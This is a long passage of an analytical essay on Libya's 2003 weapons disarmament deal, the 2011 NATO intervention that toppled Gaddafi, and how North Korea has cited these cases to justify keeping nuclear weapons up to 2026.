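In March 2003, just before the war in Iraq began, Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan foreign intelligence, told the British intelligence service MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. They asked the British to bring in the Americans. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), William Tobey, who was on the staff of Bush's National Security Council at the time, reconstructs what followed from interviews with nine former officials. Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, agreed to test the offer through their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 did most of the negotiating.

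At the first meeting, in April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He wanted a sign of good faith in return for giving up the programmes. Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing until it had verified that the programmes were gone. Meetings in May and August got no further. In September Gaddafi received the two men in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He ranted for almost fifteen minutes, calmed down and said that he wanted to "clean the file". He grew angry again when they mentioned inspections, though he would accept "visits".

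On 3 October the Americans and their allies diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto. The ship was bound for Libya with thousands of centrifuge parts in containers marked as used machinery. Bush and Blair decided to say nothing in public. On 7 October Allen told the Libyans what had been on board. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had ordered the goods before the talks started, and they agreed to a visit by British and American experts.

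During that visit, from 19 to 29 October, Libyan staff discussed missiles and chemical weapons but insisted that the nuclear work was for electricity. Some of them seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. In November, at a hotel in the English Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a personal message from Bush and a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the enrichment plant. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and showed them the warhead drawings.

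The day after the experts left, American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit. Gaddafi asked to postpone the announcement and wanted assurances that the United States was not targeting him too. At a six-hour meeting in London on 16 December, his envoys offered a draft statement that did not mention weapons. When Blair telephoned Gaddafi two days later, Gaddafi said he did not want to appear to have given in to Washington and feared an attack if he admitted to having banned weapons. Blair told him that Britain and the United States would respond well to a clear statement.

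On 19 December Shalgham announced that Libya would end its nuclear programme, destroy its chemical weapons, accept inspections and give up any missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Gaddafi endorsed the statement in a single written sentence.

### Removal and verification

The most sensitive material left Libya first. On 22 January 2004 the warhead design went to the United States. A few days later American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, including uranium gas and both of the better centrifuges. In March more than 1,000 tons of centrifuge and missile parts, including the five Scud-Cs, followed by sea. Russia took back 17 kilograms of highly enriched uranium it had supplied in the 1980s for a research reactor. By September everything Libya had bought from Khan was out of the country.

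Unlike Iraq, which had secretly destroyed its weapons and records and then could not prove it, Libya handed over the objects themselves. British and American intelligence agencies also had their own information about what Khan had sold Libya. IAEA inspectors could go wherever they asked, and they found that Libya's declarations about its nuclear work were consistent. From 29 December 2003, Libya also acted as though the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement, were already in force. The IAEA (2004) acknowledged this in a resolution that also noted Libya's past breaches with concern.

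Libya completed its nuclear disarmament, but its chemical disarmament took much longer. In 2004 it crushed its empty chemical munitions under OPCW supervision and got permission to turn its Rabta weapons plant into a medicine factory. Paula DeSutter, the American official in charge of verification, considered the conversion perhaps the most telling sign of a change of heart. But the mustard agent needed a special destruction plant in a remote part of the desert, at an estimated cost of $100 million, and Libya missed its deadlines. When the uprising against Gaddafi stopped the work in February 2011, Libya had destroyed just over half of the mustard agent. Rebel fighters later reported finding another stock, which his government may have hidden from the inspectors.

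### What Libya was promised

In the early talks of 2003, Libya asked for a non-aggression pact and other security guarantees. The British and Americans replied that they would guarantee nothing until Libya had given up its weapons. After Libya disarmed, the United States gave no guarantee. John Bolton, a hawkish State Department official whom the White House kept out of the talks, later pressed for the same sequence with North Korea, calling it the "Libya model".

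The Americans did make looser promises. They said their sanctions would end once the weapons were gone, and repeatedly told the Libyans that they wanted a change of policy, not of government. When Gaddafi asked in October 2003 whether Washington would keep its commitments, Kappes assured him that Bush was a man of his word. On 19 December Bush publicly offered leaders who abandoned such weapons "an open path to better relations". These assurances did not commit a later president to leave Gaddafi alone, but they fairly described the Bush administration's intentions, and Bush broadly kept them. He lifted most sanctions in 2004, restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006, and took Libya off the list of state sponsors of terrorism that June.

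Braut-Hegghammer reports that British and American negotiators also signalled that they would sell Libya military equipment. It is still unclear exactly what they said, or how the Libyans understood it. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center in 2023, notes that by late 2004 the Libyans were frustrated because they had received neither the weapons nor the security assurances they expected. Many of the officials Braut-Hegghammer met in 2005 and 2006 already regretted the deal. They felt cheated by its small economic benefits, and humiliated by talk that they had acted because they feared sharing Saddam's fate.

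Saif al-Islam's account suggests that his father wanted a guarantee against Western support for a popular uprising. He told Braut-Hegghammer that this risk, once the programme was gone, was one of Gaddafi's hardest considerations. His description is close to what happened in 2011, but the remark probably dates from her interviews of 2005 and 2006, in which case he was not speaking with hindsight. However, Saif had helped to negotiate the deal, and it suited him to present his father as having taken a real risk for peace. By 2011 he was telling Russian television that the bombing of Libya was "a good lesson for anybody". Nobody can question him further, because gunmen reportedly entered his compound in Zintan and shot him dead on 3 February 2026, according to Chatham House's *The killing of Saif al-Islam Gaddafi* (2026).

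Britain went further than the United States, though only after Libya had disarmed. On 26 June 2006 the two governments signed a Joint Letter on Peace and Security in Tripoli. The British ambassador to the UN sent it to the Security Council, where the French text is available as Jones Parry's *Lettre datée du 28 juin 2006*. In it Britain and Libya:

- undertook not to use or threaten force against each other's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way incompatible with the UN's purposes;
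- agreed to settle disputes by peaceful means and to respect the principle of non-interference;
- recalled that they had promised each other not to organise or encourage civil unrest or terrorism.

Only Britain promised to seek action in the Security Council if anyone attacked Libya, or threatened to, with chemical or biological weapons. It also repeated a similar promise about nuclear attack, which it had made in 1995 to all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, and agreed to help Libya strengthen its defences.

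The clause on civil unrest comes closest to addressing the fear that Saif described. It ruled out British help in starting a rebellion, but the agreement did not cover what Britain would do if Libyans rebelled on their own and Gaddafi's army began killing them. Britain also did not promise to defend Libya against an attack with conventional weapons. Pauly thinks Britain broke the agreement by joining the 2011 air campaign. That is a reasonable reading of the promise about force, although Britain could answer that the campaign was compatible with the UN's purposes because the Security Council had authorised it.

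Britain and Libya both wanted other countries to notice the letter. Nguyen's *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances* reports that Kim Howells, the minister who signed it for Britain, called it an example to other states. Libya had it sent to every OPCW member, according to the OPCW's *Communiqué by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2006). The United States had no plans for its own agreement, and one American official told Nguyen that August that it would be premature.

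### Fear, sanctions and diplomacy

Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, said the war in Iraq had frightened Gaddafi into disarming. Cheney often pointed out that the Libyan announcement came five days after Saddam's capture. This timing is the weakest part of the case, because the Libyans had shown the experts their warhead drawings before the capture, and the capture nearly stopped the deal. Even Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said the capture had nothing to do with Libya's decision.

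The broader claim, that fear of American power pushed Gaddafi towards a deal, is harder to dismiss. Critics point out that Libya approached MI6 before the invasion of Iraq, but the invasion was widely expected by March 2003, so the order of events does not prove much. Kappes thought the Libyans were deeply impressed by how quickly a small American force had overthrown the Taliban. The offers of 1992 and 1999 are better evidence against the claim, because Libya made them when no American army was nearby.

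Jentleson and Whytock think force was a factor in Libya's decision, but probably not the most important one. They argue that coercion short of war works when the demands are limited, each concession is rewarded, and the target believes it will suffer if it refuses. The Reagan administration used force and sanctions against Libya in the 1980s but also sought to remove Gaddafi, and its policy failed. UN sanctions in the 1990s had mixed results. After 1999 all three conditions held, and by then Gaddafi also had domestic reasons to settle. Libya's oilfields depended on American technology that the sanctions kept out. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for old parts to repair. Islamist rebels had also been attacking the government, and in 1998 Gaddafi sided with advisers who wanted foreign investment.

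This explains well why Gaddafi wanted a deal, but less well why he made one in December 2003. As Jentleson and Whytock acknowledge, the economy was already recovering by then. Oil revenue had risen from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year. Libya was also buying more from Khan during the years when it was supposedly becoming more willing to make a deal. Pauly thinks Gaddafi was seeking a settlement while building a bomb in case he failed to get one.

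### Pauly's table of dates

Pauly rates the Libyan case the same way as the Iraqi one. The last column covers only concessions on nuclear weapons, so it leaves out the surrender of the Lockerbie suspects.

| Date | Threat believable | Threat severe | Assurance believable | Did Libya concede? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | Low | Low | Not rated | No |
| 1986 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | High | High | Low | No |
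| 1998 | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2001 | Higher | High | Low | No |
| March 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003 | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

In 1980 Gaddafi felt safe because he trusted the Soviet Union to protect him. The American air strikes of 1986 ended that confidence, but the nuclear programme continued. Pauly doesn't claim that his theory explains the years from 1986 to 1998. During that period the United States wanted Gaddafi gone, and no promise could have made that demand acceptable to him. The problem became one of persuading him that Washington no longer sought his removal only after it had dropped the demand.

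The most important comparison is between the last two rows. The threat was already as believable and severe in March 2003 as it would be in December, but Gaddafi did not concede in March. He told Shalgham, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD." He thought the Americans had used such evidence to incriminate Saddam and would do the same to him. Over the next nine months, the assurances improved. Bush and Blair became personally involved and kept the talks secret from Israel and from officials such as Bolton, because either might have wrecked them. At the first meeting in Geneva, Allen had to rush the Libyans to another floor because Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, had walked into the breakfast room.

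Pauly also counts the handling of the *BBC China* as an assurance. The Libyans feared that a confession would give their enemies a pretext for war. The British and Americans made a confession less dangerous by showing Libya what they already knew without making it public. Saif later said that their discretion had convinced his father of their good faith.

Libya defied severe threats for seventeen years, which is strong evidence against the theory of simple intimidation. The claim that assurance was the deciding factor depends more on judgement. The rating of "high" seems generous for a leader who tried to delay the announcement in the final week. Pauly also admits that there is less direct evidence of how Tripoli received these signals than of the effort London and Washington put into sending them. The best evidence of Tripoli's view comes from Saif, who was speaking after the deal, when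 Libya had good reason to flatter both governments.

When the ship was seized, Libya lost its centrifuge parts and also learned that foreign spies were inside Khan's network. Jentleson and Whytock treat the seizure as pressure. By December, Gaddafi was deciding whether to keep a once-secret programme that his enemies now knew in detail and could probably cut off from its only important supplier.

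## Libya, 2011: whether a kept programme would have saved Gaddafi

The revolt against Gaddafi began in mid-February 2011, shortly after protesters had driven out the rulers of neighbouring Tunisia and Egypt. Fighting broke out in Benghazi, Al Bayda, Misurata and Tripoli. On 26 February the Security Council imposed an arms embargo and an asset freeze, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Gaddafi's army had retaken most of the country and was closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main stronghold and a city of nearly 700,000 people.

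On 17 March the Council passed Resolution 1973, which imposed a no-fly zone and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out an occupation force. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), ten members voted for it and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, said the resolution had a clear purpose, which was to protect Libyan civilians. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce it or what limits the engagement would have.

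French, British and American forces began bombing two days later. They stopped the column outside Benghazi, destroyed Gaddafi's air defences and hit his troops in Ajdabiya, which let the rebels retake the town. NATO took over command at the end of the month. The rebels captured Tripoli in August, and in October they caught Gaddafi near his home town of Sirte and killed him.

### From protecting civilians to removing Gaddafi

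In *President Obama's Speech on Libya*, given nine days into the bombing, Obama (2011) said he wanted Gaddafi gone but would pursue that by non-military means. He said that widening the military mission to include regime change "would be a mistake" because the coalition would splinter and the United States would probably have to send in ground troops.

Just over two weeks later, Obama signed a newspaper article, *Libya's Pathway to Peace*, with the British prime minister, David Cameron, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy. The three leaders repeated that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but also wrote that "so long as Qaddafi is in power, NATO must maintain its operations". Shackle (2011), in *Obama, Sarkozy and Cameron*, called this their first explicit statement that they were seeking regime change. The statement made Gaddafi's departure a condition for ending the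 bombing, and so revived the demand that the United States had dropped in the late 1990s.

The fullest insider account of the change is the testimony of Lord Richards, who headed the British armed forces in 2011, in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Britain first planned to evacuate its nationals and then to keep Benghazi from falling. Richards had included a pause after that so that politicians could try to negotiate with Gaddafi. Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and it got little attention in London because events were moving so fast. An increasingly influential group was arguing that nobody could protect civilians while Gaddafi ruled. Richards said that by April "we were all focused on regime change", and that the aim of protecting civilians had "morphed almost ineluctably into" that one.

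In a September 2016 report, the committee criticised Britain for letting a mission to protect civilians grow into a policy of regime change. The British government rejected the charge, according to the Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*. In its reply, quoted by Middle East Eye, the government wrote that its objective of protecting civilians and promoting stability "remained clear at all times".

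Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argues in the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* that NATO's main aim was to overthrow Gaddafi, even if that meant more harm to Libyans. He points out that NATO attacked retreating troops, and others in Sirte who threatened no civilians, and that it kept helping the rebels while they rejected the Libyan government's ceasefire offers. He also doubts that a massacre was coming in Benghazi, because Gaddafi's forces had not committed one in any town they had already retaken. Early press reports put the dead in Benghazi alone at more than 2,000, but Human Rights Watch later counted 233 across the country for the same days.

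Kuperman's figures give good reason to doubt that the danger was as great as the leaders said, but less reason to doubt that the leaders believed in it. Richards remembered a lot of talk about Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys in 1995, and his planned pause would make little sense if Britain had meant to remove Gaddafi from the start. But the government's claim that its objective had not changed is hard to reconcile with what Cameron signed in April. Ministers may have seen Gaddafi's removal as the only reliable way to protect civilians, in which case they could have made that claim sincerely. Which account is right makes no difference to a ruler wondering what disarmament might lead to, because either way foreign aircraft helped to bring down a government that had given up its nuclear programme at the request of two of the countries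 that sent them.

### Whether Libya could have had a bomb by 2011

Whether keeping his programme would have saved Gaddafi depends on what he would have kept. In the most realistic version, he refuses to disarm in December 2003, after losing the cargo of the *BBC China*.

Saif al-Islam and Matuq estimated that a bomb would take five years, which would have meant having one around the end of 2008, a little over two years before the revolt. Even if they were right about how long the work would take, a delay of two and a half years would have left Gaddafi without a weapon when the revolt began. Such a delay was plausible, since the Japanese conversion plant alone had spent twelve years in storage.

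Libya's record gave plenty of reasons to expect delays. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) recounts that Libyan scientists spent years in the 1980s trying to make centrifuges, without success. Staff often did not come to work, and the government could hardly sack them because Libya had so few scientists. Some expensive equipment stayed in its boxes because technicians feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet research reactor. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the programme "never even got close", and she traces these problems to the way Gaddafi ruled. He had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s, which made him harder to overthrow but left nobody able to manage a large technical project.

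Khan's finished enrichment plant was supposed to get round these weaknesses, since Libya would not have had to invent anything. It is the best reason to think Libya might have made more progress after 2003 than in the previous thirty years. But Libya had received only part of the plant and had little hope of getting the rest, and it would still have had to turn the enriched uranium into a working warhead. Choquette (2018), in *The Wrong Model*, says that by most accounts Libya could not have produced a weapon capable of deterring anyone by 2011, and that it would have had no means of delivering one beyond its borders. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Libya's five Scud-Cs could have reached Sicily from Tripoli, though probably not with Khan's warhead.

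A one-in-ten chance that Libya would have had a usable bomb by March 2011 seems generous, and one in fifty would be a reasonable estimate.

### What an unfinished programme would have done

Gaddafi would much more likely have faced the revolt with some centrifuges and uranium but no weapon. Even that might have affected foreign governments. *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* (Snyder, 2011) cites a New York Times article from early March 2011 about how much easier it was to deal with a Libya that had no nuclear programme. The article quoted an anonymous South Korean who expected North Korea's leaders to threaten to use their weapons if their government ever began to collapse. "Even if they are bluffing, it's going to change the entire strategy," he said.

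A bluff works only if the other side thinks the weapon might exist. In 2003 the British and Americans knew too much about Libya's programme for Gaddafi to bluff. After seven more years without inspectors they would have known less, and he might have kept them unsure of what he had. But Saddam's enemies were also unsure of what he had, and they saw that uncertainty as a reason to invade.

Nuclear material in a country at war is dangerous even without a bomb. According to Kuperman, as many as 15,000 of Gaddafi's shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles were missing after he fell. If governments had also had uranium and centrifuges to worry about, some would have wanted to avoid hastening the collapse of the Libyan state, and others would have wanted to seize the sites. Seizing them would have required ground troops, but Obama had refused to send any and the Council had ruled out an occupying force.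 An unfinished programme might therefore have made a limited air war less attractive, but it could also have led to a larger war.

The programme would first have had to survive until 2011. Bush had already threatened to destroy Libya's weapons, and Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007 met no retaliation. The war in Iraq tied down American ground forces for most of those years, but an attack on a centrifuge plant would have needed only aircraft. But the United States did not bomb North Korea, which tested a nuclear device in 2006. North Korea could threaten to destroy Seoul with conventional weapons, as Choquette notes, and Libya could make no comparable threat. An attack before 2011 was therefore far from certain, but it seems at least as likely as Libya finishing a bomb by then.

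### Bombs, mustard gas and a revolt

Even if Libya had built a few bombs, which was unlikely, they would have been almost useless against the rebels. Gaddafi wanted to rule Benghazi again, and he could not have threatened to destroy it without threatening his own supporters there and horrifying the rest of his army. A bomb would not have kept Libyans from rising up in February either. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having thousands of warheads.

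Gaddafi was already beating the rebels without a bomb. Kuperman thinks that in mid-March the war was about to end, barely six weeks after it had begun and with about 1,000 dead. Obama, who defended the intervention, gave a similar account, saying that government troops were on the outskirts of Benghazi and that foreign air power stopped them. Richards told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that he was not certain air power would have brought Gaddafi down without the militias and the Arab allies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had played a major part in the ground campaign. None of this suggests that the rebels could have won alone, so to save Gaddafi, a Libyan bomb would only have had to keep foreign forces out.

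Keeping the programme would very probably have saved Gaddafi. Braut-Hegghammer thinks states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a Libya with nuclear weapons. The intervention could not have gone ahead with much less political support. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and this one passed with ten votes and five abstentions, two of them from countries that could have vetoed it. Germany abstained because it feared heavy loss of life and a long war. Obama told Americans that they could stop Gaddafi without putting troops on the ground, and took care to hand over the leading role within days. Governments so anxious to limit their risks would hardly have accepted even a small chance of losing a city.

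Chemical weapons did not deter the allies in 2011. Libya still had nearly half of its declared mustard agent when they bombed it, and Gaddafi never used the agent. An article that the Cato Institute published after the 2015 Iran nuclear deal nevertheless says that the allies would almost certainly have kept their aircraft at home if he had possessed "nukes, chemical weapons and/or missiles".

Libya is an imperfect test of chemical deterrence because it had already crushed its declared munitions and had little or nothing to deliver the agent with. Using the agent would also have proved Gaddafi's accusers right and might have brought in the ground troops that Obama wanted to avoid. Still, Iraq's supposed chemical weapons had not deterred an invasion either, and the two cases give very little support to the idea that a chemical stockpile protects a ruler from a much stronger enemy.

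### The dispute over whether disarmament mattered

Critics of the lesson say that Gaddafi's surrender of his centrifuges was unrelated to both the Libyan uprising and NATO's bombing. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, said in 2011 that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its renunciation of nuclear weapons. In 2018 the disarmament campaigner Rebecca Johnson called it a "baseless lesson" that disarmament had led to Gaddafi's death, since Libya had never had a significant nuclear programme to give up. Perkovich (2017), in *If America Topples North Korea and Iran, What Happens Next?*, agrees that Gaddafi had no significant nuclear capability, but adds that North Korea's behaviour depends on what North Koreans believe.

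Choquette suggests that Gaddafi's greatest mistake may have been to underfund his army. Gaddafi feared that an officer would overthrow him, and after decades of neglect his troops were a "lightly armed rabble" who could not maintain their uniforms. In Choquette's view, better conventional forces might have deterred NATO as effectively as a nuclear bomb. That seems doubtful, because Iraq's much larger army did not deter the US-led coalition in 1991. But stronger air defences would have made it harder for NATO leaders to fight the war at the low cost they had promised.

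The 2003 deal also benefited Gaddafi at home. Britain and the United States gave him military and intelligence support and helped deliver some of his exiled opponents to him. One was Abdul-Hakim Belhadj, an Islamist who then spent six years in a Libyan prison, where his captors tortured him, Johnson writes. Belhadj later joined the rebellion. A ruler worried about revolt might reasonably have thought such support more useful than a warhead.

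Defenders of the lesson can accept nearly all of this. The Cato Institute article rejects North Korea's charge that the 2003 deal was a plot to disarm Libya and then attack it, but argues that the effect was the same, because disarmament removed a danger that would have made the allies hesitate. Robert Joseph, an American official who had worked on the deal, inadvertently supported this argument when he said to "imagine the possible nightmare" if Libya had still had its nuclear programme and longer-range missiles. He was praising disarmament, but a ruler in Pyongyang or Tehran could agree with him and conclude that Gaddafi should have kept both.

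Toner's denial and Joseph's relief are compatible, because disarmament could have made intervention easier without being a reason for it. Obama did not mention the nuclear deal in his speech of 28 March, either because it was irrelevant or because it had removed the problem so completely that nobody in Washington had to discuss it. The critics' better argument is that Libya had so little to give up. Braut-Hegghammer's history supports the strongest point on each side, that a bomb would probably have kept NATO out and that Libya was probably never going to have one.

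### Premises three and four

The lesson's third premise is that a government would have survived if it had kept its capability. For Gaddafi to have survived this way, a failing programme would have had to produce a bomb within about seven years, without its main supplier and without provoking an attack. If the chance of that was one in ten or less, a bomb would have saved him at most about one time in ten, however well it worked as a deterrent. An unfinished programme might have frightened NATO off in a few more cases. But keeping the programme would also have meant American sanctions, worse relations with the West and the risk of an air strike. The premise is therefore weak for Libya, and much stronger for any state that already has a working weapon.

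Gaddafi may have died believing otherwise. Even after the deal, Libyan officials disagreed about what they had given up. Braut-Hegghammer writes for the Wilson Center that some officials told her there had not been much of a programme and Libya had been well rewarded for giving it up. Others, including Saif, insisted to her that it had been a serious effort.

Libya gives much better support to the fourth premise, that nobody can hold stronger states to their promises. The Bush administration broadly kept its assurances, but its successor decided within weeks of the revolt that Gaddafi had to leave power. Obama and his allies could answer that no American had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and that he had brought the war on himself by attacking them. That reading of the 2003 bargain is correct, but it should worry another government in his position, because the assurances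 did not cover the situation in which he most needed them. Saif told Russian television, in the interview that the Stimson Center quotes, "Over one night they change their mind and they start bombing." Braut-Hegghammer, who thinks the programme was hopeless, nevertheless concludes in her Wilson Center article that trusting the United States to stand by its deals in the long term "can be a fatal mistake".

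A firmer treaty might not have solved this. It would have covered the events of 2011 only if Britain and the United States had promised in advance not to intervene while Gaddafi's army put down a rebellion, however brutally. No elected government could easily make such a promise, and Gaddafi would have been foolish to rely on one.

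## North Korea's use of the lesson, 2003 to 2026

North Korea's government declared American promises worthless eight years before NATO bombed Libya. On 6 April 2003, as American troops fought their way into Baghdad, North Korea's Foreign Ministry denounced a coming UN Security Council meeting on the country's withdrawal that January from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All but five of the treaty's members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

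The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 07 April, 2003* (2003) reprinted a statement in which North Korea's foreign ministry cited Iraq to argue that disarming through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it". The ministry said that neither world opinion nor the UN Charter had held the United States back, so even a non-aggression treaty with Washington would not prevent an attack. It said that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could do so, but did not say whether that force had to be nuclear.

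The remark about a treaty was the bigger surprise, because North Korea had been asking for one. In October 2002 the same ministry had offered to negotiate over the nuclear dispute if the United States, among other things, promised not to attack. *Supporting Online Material* (Hayes and Bruce, 2011), a collection of North Korean statements, includes that offer. A veteran American analyst told the New York Times that the change was like an earthquake of 15 on the Richter scale.

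In April 2003 the ministry complained that Washington had used the Security Council's discussion of Iraq as an excuse for war and was about to do so again. The ministry can hardly have meant that the United States had invaded a country it knew to be unarmed, because nobody outside Iraq could yet be sure that Saddam had no weapons left. The claim that Iraq fell because it lacked weapons came later.

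On the first anniversary of the invasion of Iraq, the government newspaper Minju Joson wrote that international law could not restrain the United States. KCNA's *Increased Defence Capability Called for* summarises the article, which described Americans as cowards before the strong and ferocious before the weak. Libya was shipping its centrifuge parts and longer-range missiles to the United States that month, but Minju Joson still drew its lesson only from Iraq.

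### From inspections to bargains

The war in Libya gave North Korea an example of a state that had disarmed through a deal, without first losing a war. Within days of the first air strikes in March 2011, a Foreign Ministry spokesman told KCNA that the attack taught "a serious lesson" about the need for strong self-defence, the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported. A. B. Abrams, in a guest column for Daily NK that largely takes North Korea's side, quotes the ministry as calling the 2003 deal a "mode of aggression", which some newspapers translated as an "invasion tactic". The ministry said the Americans had used sweet words such as "guarantee of security" and "improvement of relations" to disarm Libya, and had then swallowed it up by force.

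This accusation was broader than the one made in 2003. A government that distrusts inspectors can still accept a deal with weak inspections, or with inspectors from friendly countries, but better terms won't reassure a government that sees the deal itself as a trap.

The ministry also presented the war as an attack on a disarmed country and said little about the Libyans rebelling against their ruler. Experts said at the time that North Korea was working harder to keep out news of the Arab protests because it feared its own people might imitate them. Its leaders may well have privately drawn a lesson about revolts too, but they had good reason not to publish it.

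North Korea made the same argument in 2013 without naming Iraq or Libya. In March the Security Council imposed sanctions for the country's third nuclear test. North Korea's ambassador to the UN forwarded a Foreign Ministry statement that called the nuclear deterrent a "firm guarantee" of the country's sovereignty (Sin, 2013, *Letter dated 9 March 2013 from the Permanent Representative*). The ministry accused Washington of trying to bring down North Korea's system by disarming it and strangling its economy. At the end of the month Kim Jong Un told his party's Central Committee that countries in the Balkans and the Middle East had given up their deterrents under pressure and fallen victim to aggression. The Middle Eastern countries he meant were presumably Iraq and Libya.

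A KCNA commentary published in January 2016, two days after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, named both Saddam and Gaddafi. Governments were then discussing how to punish North Korea for the test. Hewitt (2016), in *N. Korea cites Kadhafi's 'destruction' in nuke test defence*, reports that KCNA called the bomb a "treasured sword" against aggression and compared asking North Korea to disarm to "wishing to see the sky fall".

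### The "Libya model" dispute of 2018

Two years later Kim Jong Un agreed to a summit with Donald Trump to discuss denuclearisation. On 28 April 2018, before they met, Trump's new national security adviser, John Bolton, said on television that the administration was "looking at the Libya model". Davenport and Atlas (2018), in *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*, explain that Bolton meant North Korea should disarm before receiving any concessions.

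Kim Kye Gwan, the first vice foreign minister, replied on 16 May. He accused Bolton and others of trying to impose on North Korea "the destiny of Libya or Iraq", according to the official English text in the Korea Policy Institute's *Imperiled DPRK-US Summit* (2018). He threatened to reconsider the summit if Washington insisted on one-sided disarmament, and called it "absolutely absurd" to compare North Korea, a nuclear weapon state, with Libya, which had been at the initial stage of nuclear development.

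Kim Kye Gwan's remark that Libya had barely started its nuclear programme fits badly with the disarmament lesson. KCNA had argued in 2016 that Libya's government fell after giving up the programme, which suggests that it had been worth keeping. North Korea could reconcile the two claims by saying that Gaddafi's mistake was to stop before he had a bomb, but it never says this explicitly in its statements.

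Trump made the dispute worse while trying to calm it. On 17 May he said that Kim Jong Un would stay in power under an agreement. But he took the "Libya model" to mean the 2011 war, and warned that the same could happen to North Korea without a deal. Mike Pence, the vice-president, repeated the warning on 21 May and, when an interviewer asked whether it was a threat, replied, "I think it's more of a fact."

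Pence was saying that Kim might end up like Gaddafi if he refused to disarm, whereas North Korea attributed Gaddafi's fate to his agreeing to disarm. Choe Son Hui, another vice foreign minister, called Pence's remarks ignorant and stupid and said the Americans could choose between talks and a "nuclear-to-nuclear showdown". Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May, hours after North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site. Kim Kye Gwan replied the next day that his government was ready to talk at any time and suggested solving the problems one by one, "in a phased way". Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore on 12 June.

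In 2018 North Korea cited Libya in refusing to disarm first. Kim Kye Gwan also refused to disarm in return for economic aid, but he repeated that his country intended to denuclearise the peninsula if the United States ended its hostile policy and nuclear threats.

### From bargains to no trade at all

Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019 and failed to agree. North Korea then sped up its weapons programme and wrote its nuclear status into the constitution in 2023.

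On 23 March 2026, three weeks into the war on Iran, Kim Jong Un told the Supreme People's Assembly, North Korea's parliament, that disarmament could not be exchanged for economic benefits or security guarantees. He said the state of the world "clearly teaches what the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace is". Reuters' *Kim Jong Un says North Korea’s nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South* (2026) reports that he also said his country no longer considered itself under threat and now had the power to threaten others. He did not name Iran, but he accused the United States of "state terrorism", which Dawn's *North Korea’s Kim vows ‘irreversible’ nuclear status, warns Seoul of ‘merciless’ response* (2026) took as a reference to the attacks there.

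In June, Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the nuclear policy a "line of no retreat". The United States, Japan and South Korea jointly called for disarmament, and on 14 June a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that denuclearisation was "an irreversibly finalised matter", according to AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). A week later Kim Jong Un told a party meeting that acting as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with a dangerous world. He blamed American greed for bloodshed in Europe and the Middle East, according to Reuters' *North Korea's Kim says country will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026).

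North Korea also aimed these statements at Beijing and Moscow. Analysts cited in Park's (2026) *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify 'irreversible' nuclear status* thought Pyongyang wanted Chinese and Russian support before the Americans finished with Iran and turned to North Korea. This seems to have had some success, since neither government's official account of Xi Jinping's visit to Pyongyang around that time mentioned denuclearisation.

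| Date | Speaker | Countries named | What the speaker rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2003 | Foreign Ministry | Iraq | Disarming through inspection; relying on a non-aggression treaty |
| March 2004 | Minju Joson | Iraq | Relying on international law |
| March 2011 | Foreign Ministry | Libya | Disarming in return for assurances and better relations |
| 9 March 2013 | Foreign Ministry | Neither Iraq nor Libya | Sanctions |
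| 31 March 2013 | Kim Jong Un | None, but he mentioned the Middle East | Giving up a deterrent under pressure |
| January 2016 | KCNA | Iraq and Libya | Giving up a nuclear programme under pressure |
| May 2018 | Kim Kye Gwan | Iraq and Libya | Disarming first and collecting rewards later |
| March 2026 | Kim Jong Un | None, but he implied Iran | Trading weapons for aid or assurances |
| June 2026 | Foreign Ministry and Kim Jong Un | None, but Kim mentioned the Middle East | Denuclearisation on any terms |

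North Korea has come to reject a broader range of demands, though not steadily. Its Foreign Ministry had already dismissed a non-aggression treaty in 2003, and Kim Kye Gwan was more flexible in 2018 than KCNA had been in 2016. The clearest change came after the 2019 Hanoi summit. Until then, North Korean officials had complained about the terms of disarmament, but by 2026 they were refusing to discuss it.

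### The arsenal and the talks in late 2026

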